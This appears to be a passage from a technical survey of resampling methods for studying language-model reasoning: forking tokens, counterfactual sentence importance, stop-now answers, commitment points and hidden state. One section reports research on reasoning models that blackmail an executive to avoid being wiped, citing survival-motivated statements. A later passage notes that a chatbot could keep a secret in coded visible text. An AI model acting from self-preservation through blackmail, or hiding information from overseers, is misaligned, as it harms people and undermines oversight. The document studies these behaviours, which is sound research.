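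The second test, a *survival analysis*, covers the tokens that greedy decoding did not choose. The *hazard* $h_t$ at each position is the total probability of the alternative tokens whose outcome distribution is far from that of the chosen token. The survival rate is the product of $1-h_t$ over all positions, so twenty positions with a hazard of 5% each give a survival rate of 0.36. With two possible answers, the threshold for "far" in the main results is a shift of about 0.42 in the probability of each answer. Sampling noise rarely produces a gap that large with 30 continuations per branch.

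The analysis used about a million tokens per base path, or two dollars at GPT-3.5 prices, so Bigelow and colleagues limited it to 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

| Task | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Questions with at least one change point | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% | 0.20 |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |
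| AQuA | Multiple-choice math word problems | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8k | Math word problems with free answers | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |

In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. For the first 33 tokens, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable, at around 40%. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and the probability that it would give the wrong answer, Mia Sara, rose to nearly 100%. Someone who looked only at the final tokens would have seen this near certainty and missed the earlier uncertainty.

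Some forks were at less obvious places. In a GSM8k problem about electricity use, the most probable final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it continued with "by". The correct answer, 21, had been the most probable at the start but had disappeared by then. The parenthesis carries no information about the answer, but it leads the model to write a different phrase, which later steps build on. Other forks were trivial. In many LastLetter texts, the distribution stayed spread out until the model began to write the answer, then collapsed because the text had revealed it.

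Low token probability does not explain the forks. A token's probability had a slight positive correlation with the chance of a change point there, and many of the clearest forks were at tokens the model had been likely to choose.

The survival rates are harder to interpret, and they are weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the change points. Bigelow and colleagues conclude from them that a text will probably have a major shift in its likely outcome during generation, but the CoinFlip results conflict with this. GPT-3.5 was nearly certain of its answer from the first token in most of those questions, yet the average survival rate was only 0.20. If the likely answer has probability 0.98 at the start, the stopping theorem from the previous section implies that at most about 5% of sampled texts can ever reach a point where its probability is 0.56 or lower. A possible reason for the gap is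 that the calculation multiplies hazards along one fixed path, while a sampled text leaves that path at the first different token, even if that token doesn't affect the outcome. Bigelow and colleagues also found no correlation between a text's survival rate and its number of change points.

### How much of the movement was noise

With 30 continuations per branch, some of the movement in these curves must have been sampling error. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Forking Fast*, using 100 exam questions from a short version of MMLU and two 8-billion-parameter models. They branched at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that writes much longer texts. The main dataset has 200 continuations per branch and took 1.77 billion tokens. For two questions, they drew 1,000 continuations per branch. An AI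 agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

With 1,000 continuations, the jagged curves became smooth almost everywhere. The distribution of answers stayed constant or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed abruptly at only a few positions.

To test whether the jitter was sampling error, the researchers split the 1,000 continuations into separate groups of equal size and compared the groups' estimates for the same position. They measured the differences by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Sampling error should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, where $S$ is the group size, so plotting the distance against $S$ on logarithmic scales should give a slope of −0.5. The measured slope was −0.49, and the differences were within 2% of the predicted size. In the full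 dataset, the slopes were between about −0.46 and −0.48.

Independent draws from a fixed distribution have to behave this way, so the slope mostly confirms that the sampling worked as intended. The smoothness tells us more, because nothing in the counting procedure makes neighboring positions agree. It fits the limit on forking values from the previous section. If $q$ really moved by 0.1 at every one of 200 tokens, the squared changes would add up to 2, whereas their average over sampled texts cannot exceed 0.25. (The base paths here were greedy, so the limit does not strictly apply to them.)

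If neighboring positions have nearly the same distribution, they can share their data. Twenty continuations at each of ten positions in a flat stretch are about as good as 200 at one position. The smoothing method in *Forking Fast* uses this in three stages:

1. A change-point algorithm divides the base path into segments at the likely forks.
2. Within each segment, the method pools the counts from nearby positions, giving closer positions more weight. It never pools across a fork.
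3. Cross-validation chooses the settings, such as how widely to pool. With 20 continuations per position, for example, the method fits the curve to 16 and checks how well it predicts the other four.

The gain is largest when data are scarce. The next table gives the factor by which smoothing multiplied the effective number of continuations.

| Continuations drawn | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | DeepSeek, by sentence |
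|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

When branching at every token, 30 continuations with smoothing are about as accurate as 220 without it. Branching at fewer positions also reduces computation, but it can miss forks. With 30 continuations, the error near forks rose from 0.067 when branching at every fourth token to 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. Wider spacing hardly changed the error, since the method had already missed the fork.

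Smoothing helps least at the largest forks, which are usually the ones of most interest. It clearly helped near forks where the distribution changed by at least 0.10. The advantage disappeared at a threshold of 0.15, and at 0.20, which only 21 questions reached, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw counts. Large forks are also the easiest to confirm without smoothing, since about 100 continuations on each side put a change from 0.5 to 0.7 three standard errors from zero. It therefore makes sense to use smoothing to find candidate forks and then sample extra continuations to check them.

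The method's uncertainty intervals are also too narrow. On the questions used to develop the method, its 90% intervals contained the true value between 48% and 64% of the time, and the authors recommend using only the point estimates. They tested only multiple-choice questions with short continuations, of at most 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for DeepSeek. These tests don't show whether the curves would be equally smooth for a long essay or a day's work by an AI agent.

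These results revise the 2024 account by Bigelow and colleagues, who described GPT-3.5's behavior as "considerably more chaotic" than its confident answers suggested. Most tokens barely affect the outcome, though a few change it a great deal. The constant jitter in the estimated probability from token to token was probably an artifact of small samples. The large forks were not an artifact, because 30 continuations are enough to detect a jump from near zero to near 100%, but small forks estimated from that many continuations remain doubtful.

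The same caution applies to newer models. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) estimated the chance of a correct answer at up to 128 line breaks per solution, using 16 continuations at each. In one solution to a competition math problem by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, the estimate changed by at least 0.25 eight times, and then every continuation was correct for a long stretch. Some of the eight changes are probably noise. With 16 continuations per estimate, noise alone produces a gap that large about one time in five when the true chance is 0.5. The squares of eight real changes of that size would also add up to at least 0.5, while the average of that sum across solutions can't exceed 0.25. The estimates in the final stretch are more reliable, because sampling noise is small when the true chance is near 100%.

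That paper also compared ways of choosing where to branch. Choosing by the entropy of the next token worked about as well as picking line breaks without looking at the content. Entropy did better in tests by Zhao and colleagues, but those covered all tokens. Entropy seems to help little when choosing among the boundaries between steps.

### What a reasoning step causes

Researchers who read a chain of thought usually want to know which steps led to the answer. A single chain of thought cannot show this, because the answer might have been the same without a given step. In a hiring experiment in *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

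Resampling can separate the two. Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 continuations that keep a sentence $s$ and 100 that start just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence $s'$ in its place. They discard the cases where $s'$ means much the same as $s$, as judged by a language model that converts sentences to lists of numbers and compares them. The *counterfactual importance* of the sentence is then

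$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A\mid s'\not\approx s)\;\|\;p(A\mid s)\,\right]$$

where $A$ is the final answer and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero if they are identical. They applied this to 20 solutions to ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, since a sentence can't change an outcome that never varies. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had the highest importance. Calculations and recalled facts had less, probably because they often follow from a plan that the model has already chosen. (Cutting off the reasoning and asking for an answer at once gives a different ranking, with calculations at the top.)

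### Ideas that return after removal

Macar and colleagues try to fix a weakness in counterfactual importance. If a researcher removes an idea from a chain of thought, the model often writes it again a few sentences later, and the outcome then stays the same even if the idea was essential.

The *resilience* score counts how many times an idea must be removed before it stops reappearing. The researcher resamples the text from the sentence expressing the idea onward, then finds the closest match to that sentence in the new text. If the match is close enough, the researcher resamples from that match, repeating until no close match appears. A second measure, *counterfactual++ importance*, repeats the earlier comparison using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

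Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario adapted from Anthropic's research on misaligned AI agents. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that this executive is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair. The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

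Many of these chains contain statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like a motive. These statements had the lowest resilience of any category, disappearing after about one to four removals. Their counterfactual++ importance was also negligible, about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near even odds, that is a change of two to four percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. The original importance measure had shown little difference between the categories.

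This is evidence that the talk of survival did not drive the blackmail, although it covers only the written sentences, not anything the network may compute without writing it down. Macar and colleagues describe it as a null result, not as proof that self-preservation plays no role. Planning sentences score higher partly because of how the measure selects continuations, since a continuation that never contains anything like "threaten to expose the affair" can hardly end in blackmail.

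### Editing by hand and resampling

Researchers have often tested how much a model's reasoning matters by inserting a sentence of their own and checking whether the answer changes. Macar and colleagues call this an *off-policy* edit, since the model might never have written that sentence at that point. The *on-policy* alternative is to sample many next sentences from the model and keep one with the desired content, such as a doubt or an ethical concern.

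They inserted both kinds of sentence into the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. On average, sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context had little effect on the final behavior. Resampled sentences had larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. In later conference slides, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites a sentence that does not fit. The model receives only the tokens, not their source, so the difference must come from the wording and how well it suits the context.

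The immediate effects differed less than the final ones. A resampled sentence had no effect on the next 128 characters of the blackmail reasoning 11% of the time, compared with 24% to 28% for the other kinds of sentence. It changed the plan 67% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% for the others.

Math problems were an exception, with resampled sentences having no immediate effect 32% of the time and handwritten ones only 9%. The handwritten sentences also changed the plan more often. A correction such as "check that sum again" may work in almost any calculation, while a doubt about a strategy has to refer to that strategy. Handwritten edits can therefore be informative, but when one has no effect, the sentence may not have fit the text.

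### Influences without a forking point

Some influences on an answer never appear as a fork. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. They found 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of that chain into a prompt without the hint and generated 100 continuations, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

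The share of continuations that ended with the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers had selected chains that ended with that answer, but it could have come in one jump. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted reasoning. A search for forking points would miss this kind of influence, even with unlimited continuations.

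Spreading the samples across many chains of thought can help here. In the hiring experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The researchers used eight resumes and varied only the candidate's name, which suggested a gender and ethnicity. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version and drew one continuation from each sentence. One continuation gives almost no information about a single sentence, but grouping similar sentences from all the chains and averaging their outcomes gives a usable estimate for the group.

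Most groups of sentences had small effects. Remarks that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" by up to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the resume. For one resume, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. Sentences that favored an interview appeared somewhat more often for candidates whose names suggested a Black woman than for those whose names suggested a white man, with a correlation of 0.25. In a separate regression that did not use resampling, the kinds of sentences that appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these two groups of candidates. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight resumes.

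## The answer available now and the answer at the end

Resampling estimates how a chain of thought is likely to end, but not what the model would answer if its reasoning stopped at the current prefix. Researchers get this *stop-now answer* by cutting the reasoning off and making the model answer immediately. It can be right when the final answer is wrong, and vice versa.

### Two probabilities at one prefix

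Suppose two half-written solutions, A and B, each have a 50% chance of ending with the correct answer. If the model stops and answers now, it will be right 75% of the time for A and 25% of the time for B. Stopping now therefore raises expected accuracy by 25 percentage points for A and lowers it by 25 for B. A perfect forecast of the eventual probability is 50% for both, so it can't be used to decide which one to stop.

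Zhou and colleagues use this example in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* to distinguish two quantities. The "verdict", $q_t$, is the probability that the model's final answer will be correct. The "commitment", written here as $c_t$, is the probability that the model would be correct if it stopped and answered now.

Once a text is finished there is no reasoning left to cut off, so the stop-now answer is the final answer and both quantities are 1 or 0. The expected value of $c$ at the end is therefore $q_t$, and the expected sum of all future changes in $c$ must make up the difference:

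$$q_t-c_t=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j\ge t}(c_{j+1}-c_j)\,\middle|\,x_{\le t}\right]$$

For solution A this sum is −0.25, so further reasoning will on average make the current answer worse. An exact $q_t$ has no predictable drift, for the reasons given earlier, but $c_t$ can drift in either direction. A steady forecast of final correctness is therefore no evidence that continuing is harmless, because the forecast already includes any expected damage. (If tokens cost money, stopping can also make sense when $q_t$ is slightly higher than $c_t$.)

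The answer a model gives when stopped early depends on how it is prompted. Zhou and colleagues close the reasoning block, add the words "Final Answer" with an opening bracket, and let the model complete the answer greedily. For 160 truncated solutions, they also closed the block without adding anything. In 69% of those cases, the model wrote no final answer within 220 tokens, usually because it went back to reasoning. When it did answer, the two methods' answers were either both correct or both wrong 86% of the time.

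### How often continuing loses a correct answer

To measure the gap between the answer available now and the answer at the end, Zhou and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve competition-style math problems in up to 4,096 tokens each. Every 512 tokens, they had the model answer immediately on a separate branch, leaving the original solution undisturbed. If an immediate answer was correct within the first 2,048 tokens, they kept the solution's text up to the first checkpoint where this happened. This gave 379 prefixes, chosen without regard to how the solutions ended, and the model generated four new continuations from each.

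The forced answer is decoded greedily, so at a given prefix it is either right or wrong. It was right at all 379 prefixes, so $c_t$ is 1 and the gap is the chance that the continued generation ends with a wrong answer. On average, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 5.2.

A few problems caused most of the losses. At 348 of the prefixes, all four continuations kept the correct answer. At the 12 prefixes whose original solutions had ended wrong, new continuations kept the correct answer only 48% of the time, compared with 98% elsewhere. Those 12 prefixes, 3% of the total, account for nearly half the losses. If the original failures had been bad luck, new continuations from those prefixes should have done as well as continuations from the other prefixes.

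A larger run, with eight new solutions to each of 367 problems (2,936 in total), gave a similar rate. In 100 of these solutions, the model would have answered correctly if stopped early on but ended with a wrong answer. Ten problems produced 40% of these cases. The rate depends somewhat on how often one checks the model's answer. In a set of 240 solutions, checking every 512 tokens found five such cases and checking every 256 tokens found seven.

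### A wrong hint changes one answer and not the other

At 90 of these prefixes, Zhou and colleagues inserted a remark that the earlier work contained an error, along with a wrong number presented as the correct answer. Before the remark, the stop-now answer was correct in all 90 cases. Right after it, the stop-now answer was correct in 32% of cases and matched the wrong number in 64%.

The hint hardly changed the final answers. With it, 93.6% of continuations ended correctly, compared with 94.4% without it, and only 5% ended with the suggested number. Stopping right after the hint would have lowered accuracy by about 61 percentage points. An observer who tracked only the answer the model would give if stopped immediately would have seen it change sharply and might have stopped the generation there, while an exact forecast of the final answer would barely have moved. This fits Macar and colleagues'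 finding that handwritten insertions often have little effect on the final outcome because the later text overrides them.

### Why accuracy seems to fall in long solutions

Researchers often plot the accuracy of stop-now answers against the number of tokens written so far, averaging over the solutions that are still running. These curves tend to fall after a while. Because solutions leave the average as they finish, a curve can fall even if no answer ever changes, so the fall doesn't by itself show that too much reasoning makes answers worse.

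Accuracy among unfinished solutions can fall even when no answer changes, because easy problems tend to finish early and correctly, leaving the harder ones. This effect is *survivorship*. For example, if three of four solutions have a correct current answer and the fourth has a wrong one, accuracy is 75%. When two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the remaining two is 50%.

Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects exactly. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the stop-now answer after $T$ tokens is correct and 0 otherwise, let $\tau$ be the length of the finished solution, and let $M(T)$ be the average of $A(T)$ over solutions that reach length $T$. For a later length $T'$,

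$$M(T')-M(T)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T')-A(T)\mid\tau\ge T']}_{\text{answers changing}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T)\mid\tau\ge T']-\mathbb{E}[A(T)\mid\tau\ge T]}_{\text{solutions finishing}}$$

The proof adds and subtracts the same term. The next table gives the changes in percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, except in the last row, which covers 4,096 to 16,384.

| Model | Accuracy of unfinished solutions | Due to answers changing | Due to solutions finishing |
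|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning 3.8B | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, longer limit | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

The answers of solutions still in progress improved in every row, though the improvement in the last row is uncertain because its interval includes zero. But accuracy among unfinished solutions fell in every row except Qwen3.5 2B, each time because the solutions that had finished left the group.

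A check without forced stops during the reasoning supports the same conclusion. Across all solutions, accuracy fell by about nine points for every additional 512 tokens of total length. Among solutions that ended on their own, it fell by only one to two and a half points, so most of the apparent decline came from solutions that had hit the token limit.

### What an ideal stopping rule could gain

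The identity for $q_t-c_t$ also limits how much early stopping can improve accuracy. Stopping helps only at prefixes where continuing would lower accuracy, and these were rare. Zhou and colleagues tested an ideal rule on held-out solutions, which uses the correct answer to stop each solution at its best checkpoint. It raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

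The test sets contained only 110 and 80 solutions, so each of these gains amounts to two solutions. The exact figures mean little, but they fit the low rate of losses found with the larger samples. The ideal rule also saved 39% of the tokens, which is a much larger benefit. None of the 44 practical rules tested on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

These experiments used only math problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They do not show how often a much larger model reaches a correct answer and then ends with a wrong one, or whether an agent working for hours does so.

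### Dating when an answer settles

Restarting a model from earlier and earlier prefixes can help show when its answer settles if the restarts use random sampling, because the continuations can then differ. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that the test is uninformative with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so restarting from any point in a greedy text reproduces the rest of that text, and the answer looks settled from the first token, however hard the question is.

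Zhang and colleagues instead calculate how probable each possible verdict would be if the model wrote it next. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required several lines of work before a line with the verdict. At each position they computed

$$\delta=\ln P(\text{the "yes" verdict})-\ln P(\text{the "no" verdict})$$

The commitment point is the first position where $\delta$ favors the eventual verdict by at least 2 (a probability of about 0.88) and after which the favored verdict never changes. On average, it came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, in texts where the verdict came after roughly 37 to 54 tokens. This gap was shorter in a stricter replication. In eight texts, the preference settled early on a wrong verdict, which the model then gave, so an answer that settles early is not necessarily more likely to be correct.

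Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) study longer reasoning in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut the text after every sentence, force the model to answer, and record its confidence in that answer. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence that raises this confidence the most. Every text has such a sentence by definition, so the evidence for a real boundary is the size of the increase. In solutions to math problems by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

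The boundary fell 43% to 68% of the way through the reasoning for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test, and 13% to 23% of the way through for Google's Gemma 4. Before the boundary, some texts included one or more confident guesses that the model later abandoned. These texts were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. Different solutions to the same problem also tended to include the same wrong guesses.

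AI agents can take longer to settle on an action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-20b as an agent in a small text-based grid world, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The model wrote some reasoning before each move, and the researchers forced it to choose one of the four directions at many points in that reasoning. They consider the model committed from the point after which its forced choice never changes.

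The model's choice of move stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes. The probability of the move the model eventually made rose gradually, from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Since gpt-oss-20b also produced the sharp jumps in math, the difference must come from the task or the method of measurement, not the model. Selection may explain part of the difference, because Scalena and colleagues kept only texts in which reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5.

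The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers to six factual questions about the grid changed in only 14 of those cases. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction.

These works, and the account by Zhou and colleagues, use "commitment" for four different things:

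| Source | What "commitment" means | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | The probability that the stop-now answer is correct | Continuing from a correct answer loses 3.6 points on average |
| Scalena and colleagues | The sentence that most increases confidence in the forced answer | 13% to 68% of the way through, depending mostly on the model |
| Zhang and colleagues | The first point with a clear preference for the eventual verdict that never flips afterwards | 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict |
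| Okcu and colleagues | The point after which the forced move never changes | Halfway through the reasoning (median) |

Only the definition by Zhou and colleagues involves correctness. The other three concern which answer the model favors, whether or not it is right.

The definitions that require the preference never to change again can be applied only once the text is finished. Even then, a preference that stayed the same in one text might have changed in another continuation from the same prefix. In the grid world, the preferred move still changed at about 2% of the checkpoints in the last tenth of the reasoning, or roughly 15 late changes per hundred decisions, given around 77 checkpoints per decision. To find out whether an outcome was settled at a given point, one has to resample from there and see whether $q$ is close to 0 or 1.

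Answers also don't always settle early. In a test described in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and took its answer. The answer was correct 14% of the time after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the complete chain. Of the attempts that ended with the correct answer, fewer than 4% already had it after one step.

### Easy and hard questions

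How early an answer is available depends partly on the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, from a partial chain of thought: a probe on the activations, a forced answer, and a second language model that read the text and reported whether it had indicated an answer yet.

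On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while the reader of the text reached similar accuracy later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative" because the text continues as if the question were still open. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

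Their mismatch measure compares how fast the probe's accuracy and the text reader's accuracy rise, so a value near zero means they rise together. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. With the smallest DeepSeek model, the probe started near chance even on the exam questions and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning.

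Scalena and colleagues found instead that model family mattered more than difficulty. But they excluded every question that the model could answer correctly without any reasoning, where one would expect the most performative text, so the two results may be compatible.

Mismatches between the text and the activations seem to be common. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports that, across nine models and seven benchmarks, the answer settled internally at the same point as the text stated it on only 62% of steps. In most of the mismatches, the model kept writing out reasoning after the answer had settled.

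A probe may detect a word the model is about to write instead of the answer it will eventually give. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles whose solutions mention several candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time, but a similar probe identified the final answer only 22% of the time, close to the chance rate of 19%. With a different model, probe and set of exam questions, the final answer was much easier to identify than the next candidate. The early signals on easy exam questions may therefore reflect the final answer, but a successful probe does not establish this unless the final answer is tested separately from the next candidate.

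### Whether the later reasoning is idle

The rest of a model's reasoning can be useful even when the final answer was already available halfway through, because checking an answer often leaves it unchanged. Suppose the model would get 90 problems out of 100 right if it stopped halfway, and the remaining reasoning fixes half of the errors without introducing new ones. The answer stays the same on 95 problems, but stopping halfway on all of them would lower accuracy from 95% to 90%.

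The experiment with wrong hints produced such corrections. Without the hint, continuing from those prefixes almost always led back to the answer already available. With the hint, continuing from nearly the same text restored the correct answer in most of the cases where the stop-now answer had become wrong. Corrections also occur without an artificial hint. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python 3 on which a probe gave DeepSeek-R1 a 90% probability of choosing an answer that fits Python 2. The difference between the versions came up in the text at the 38th step, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the right answer.

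Expressions of doubt are also more common when the answer is less certain. Boppana and colleagues counted reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the exam questions. These occurred in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps in other responses. This difference of about a factor of two is more modest than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. They also did not reliably come just before or after a shift.

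The evidence that some reasoning doesn't affect the answer is strongest on easy questions. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on the exam questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the omitted text made no difference to the answer, though some of it evidently did.

Scalena and colleagues tried to test the later text directly by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition math problems and then forcing an answer. Changing 20% of the numbers before the commitment boundary left the answer intact in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came after it. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

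They conclude that the reasoning after the boundary is "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. But their comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because the model still had an intact copy of the earlier work when they altered the later text, whereas they removed everything after the earlier work when they altered that. Even with the intact copy, altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the model was using the later text.

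Some of those changes may have come from copying. *The Last Word Often Wins* reports that a model given a finished chain of thought tends to take the answer from the text instead of retracing the steps. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026), three versions of a model from successive stages of training solved addition problems using one another's written reasoning. All three did best with the text from the most fully trained version, which suggests that the written steps were useful, but part of the benefit may have come from copying answers already in the text.

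New text could change the grid-world agent's choice even late in its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence stating that the second most probable move was correct. This changed the forced choice every time when the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed it less than 10% of the time. They measured the choice immediately after the insertion, so further reasoning might have reversed many of these changes, as with the wrong hints in math.

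These tests all measure the later text by its effect on a forced answer. Scalena and colleagues warn that this text may have other uses, such as supporting a later turn in the conversation, and that greedy forced answers don't reveal changes in probability that leave the most likely answer the same. If the probability of the most likely answer rises from 0.6 to 0.95, the forced answer stays the same, but the share of sampled answers that differ from it falls from 40% to 5%.

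## Whether anything is hidden behind the partial text

A probe can sometimes decode a model's final answer from its activations long before the answer appears in the text. This may look as if the model has chosen an ending and is withholding it. Whether a model can do that depends on which of three meanings of "hidden state" is used.

Activations are hidden from users, but anyone with the model can recompute them from the text. A latent variable, such as a topic or a persona, is an unobserved quantity that an observer posits to explain and predict a text, and it need not match anything inside the computer. Private state is information that a system keeps from step to step without showing it. If two copies of a model have the same settings and the same visible text, only private state can make them assign different probabilities to the same continuation.

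After a language model is told to think of a word, its activations may make "planet" a more likely answer. They do so equally in every copy of the model that reads the same text, because the only randomness in the activations comes from the tokens in that text.

A plain chatbot has no private state. At every turn, the software sends the model the whole conversation again, together with any instructions from the developer. Users may not see those instructions, but they are part of the prompt and so part of the prefix. Other chatbots write text that the user doesn't see, and it matters how long the software keeps that text.

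| Chatbot | What determines the activations | Private state during a reply | Private state between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The conversation | None | None |
| Hidden reasoning, discarded after each turn | The conversation and the current reasoning | The current reasoning | None |
| Private notes or reasoning that stays | The conversation and all the private text | The notes and reasoning | The notes or earlier reasoning |

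An observer can assume a latent variable for any of the three. "Private" here means hidden from the user, since a developer who can read the notes has the complete text.

The middle row describes many systems up to 2025, but this arrangement is becoming less common. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the service discards earlier reasoning for older Claude models and keeps it by default for newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and all later Opus models. Keeping the reasoning can preserve a secret only if the model wrote it there.

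### Twenty questions and superposition

In the game of twenty questions, a host thinks of an object and a guesser tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot told to play host and think of an object without naming it generates each answer on the spot to fit its earlier answers, rather than picking an object and sticking to it as a person would.

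In their test, the user gives up and asks for the object, and the chatbot names one that fits all its answers. When the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits equally well. An honest host who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one every time.

*Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) turns this into a classroom exercise and reports a game with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The chatbot had already said that its object was man-made. Asked 16 times from that same point whether the object was relatively small, it said yes 14 times and no twice. One game that continued from a "yes" ended with a lamp, and one that continued from a "no" ended with a car. No single object fits both games, so the two endings are better evidence than the mixed answers that the chatbot had not already settled on an object. The mixed answers alone would prove little,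 because a host with a lamp in mind might answer either way about whether it was "relatively small".

Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible objects as existing "in superposition", and they extend the idea to the characters that a chatbot plays. The term comes from quantum physics, but they define it as a probability distribution over the possible characters. If a lamp and a car are in superposition, the text so far leaves both possible. This does not mean that the network contains a list of candidates, and they explicitly take no position on whether or how the network represents them. Superposition also doesn't guarantee that the chatbot's answers will be consistent. They note that the chatbot could easily get around the problem by recording an object in a hidden monologue, or in coded form in the visible text.

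Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for a chosen number by adding up probabilities. They told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number, with 200 separate trials for each of the ten. If an honest host holds exactly one number, the probabilities of "yes" must add up to 1:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{yes to }i)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}P(\text{the number is }i)=1$$

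For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05, which means they answered no to almost every number. When models did answer yes, it was most often to 7. A sum near 1 is weaker evidence than a sum near 0, because a host that drew a new number for every question would also score exactly 1. A sum near 1 can also seemingly be a coincidence, as with one version of GPT-4o that scored 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty.

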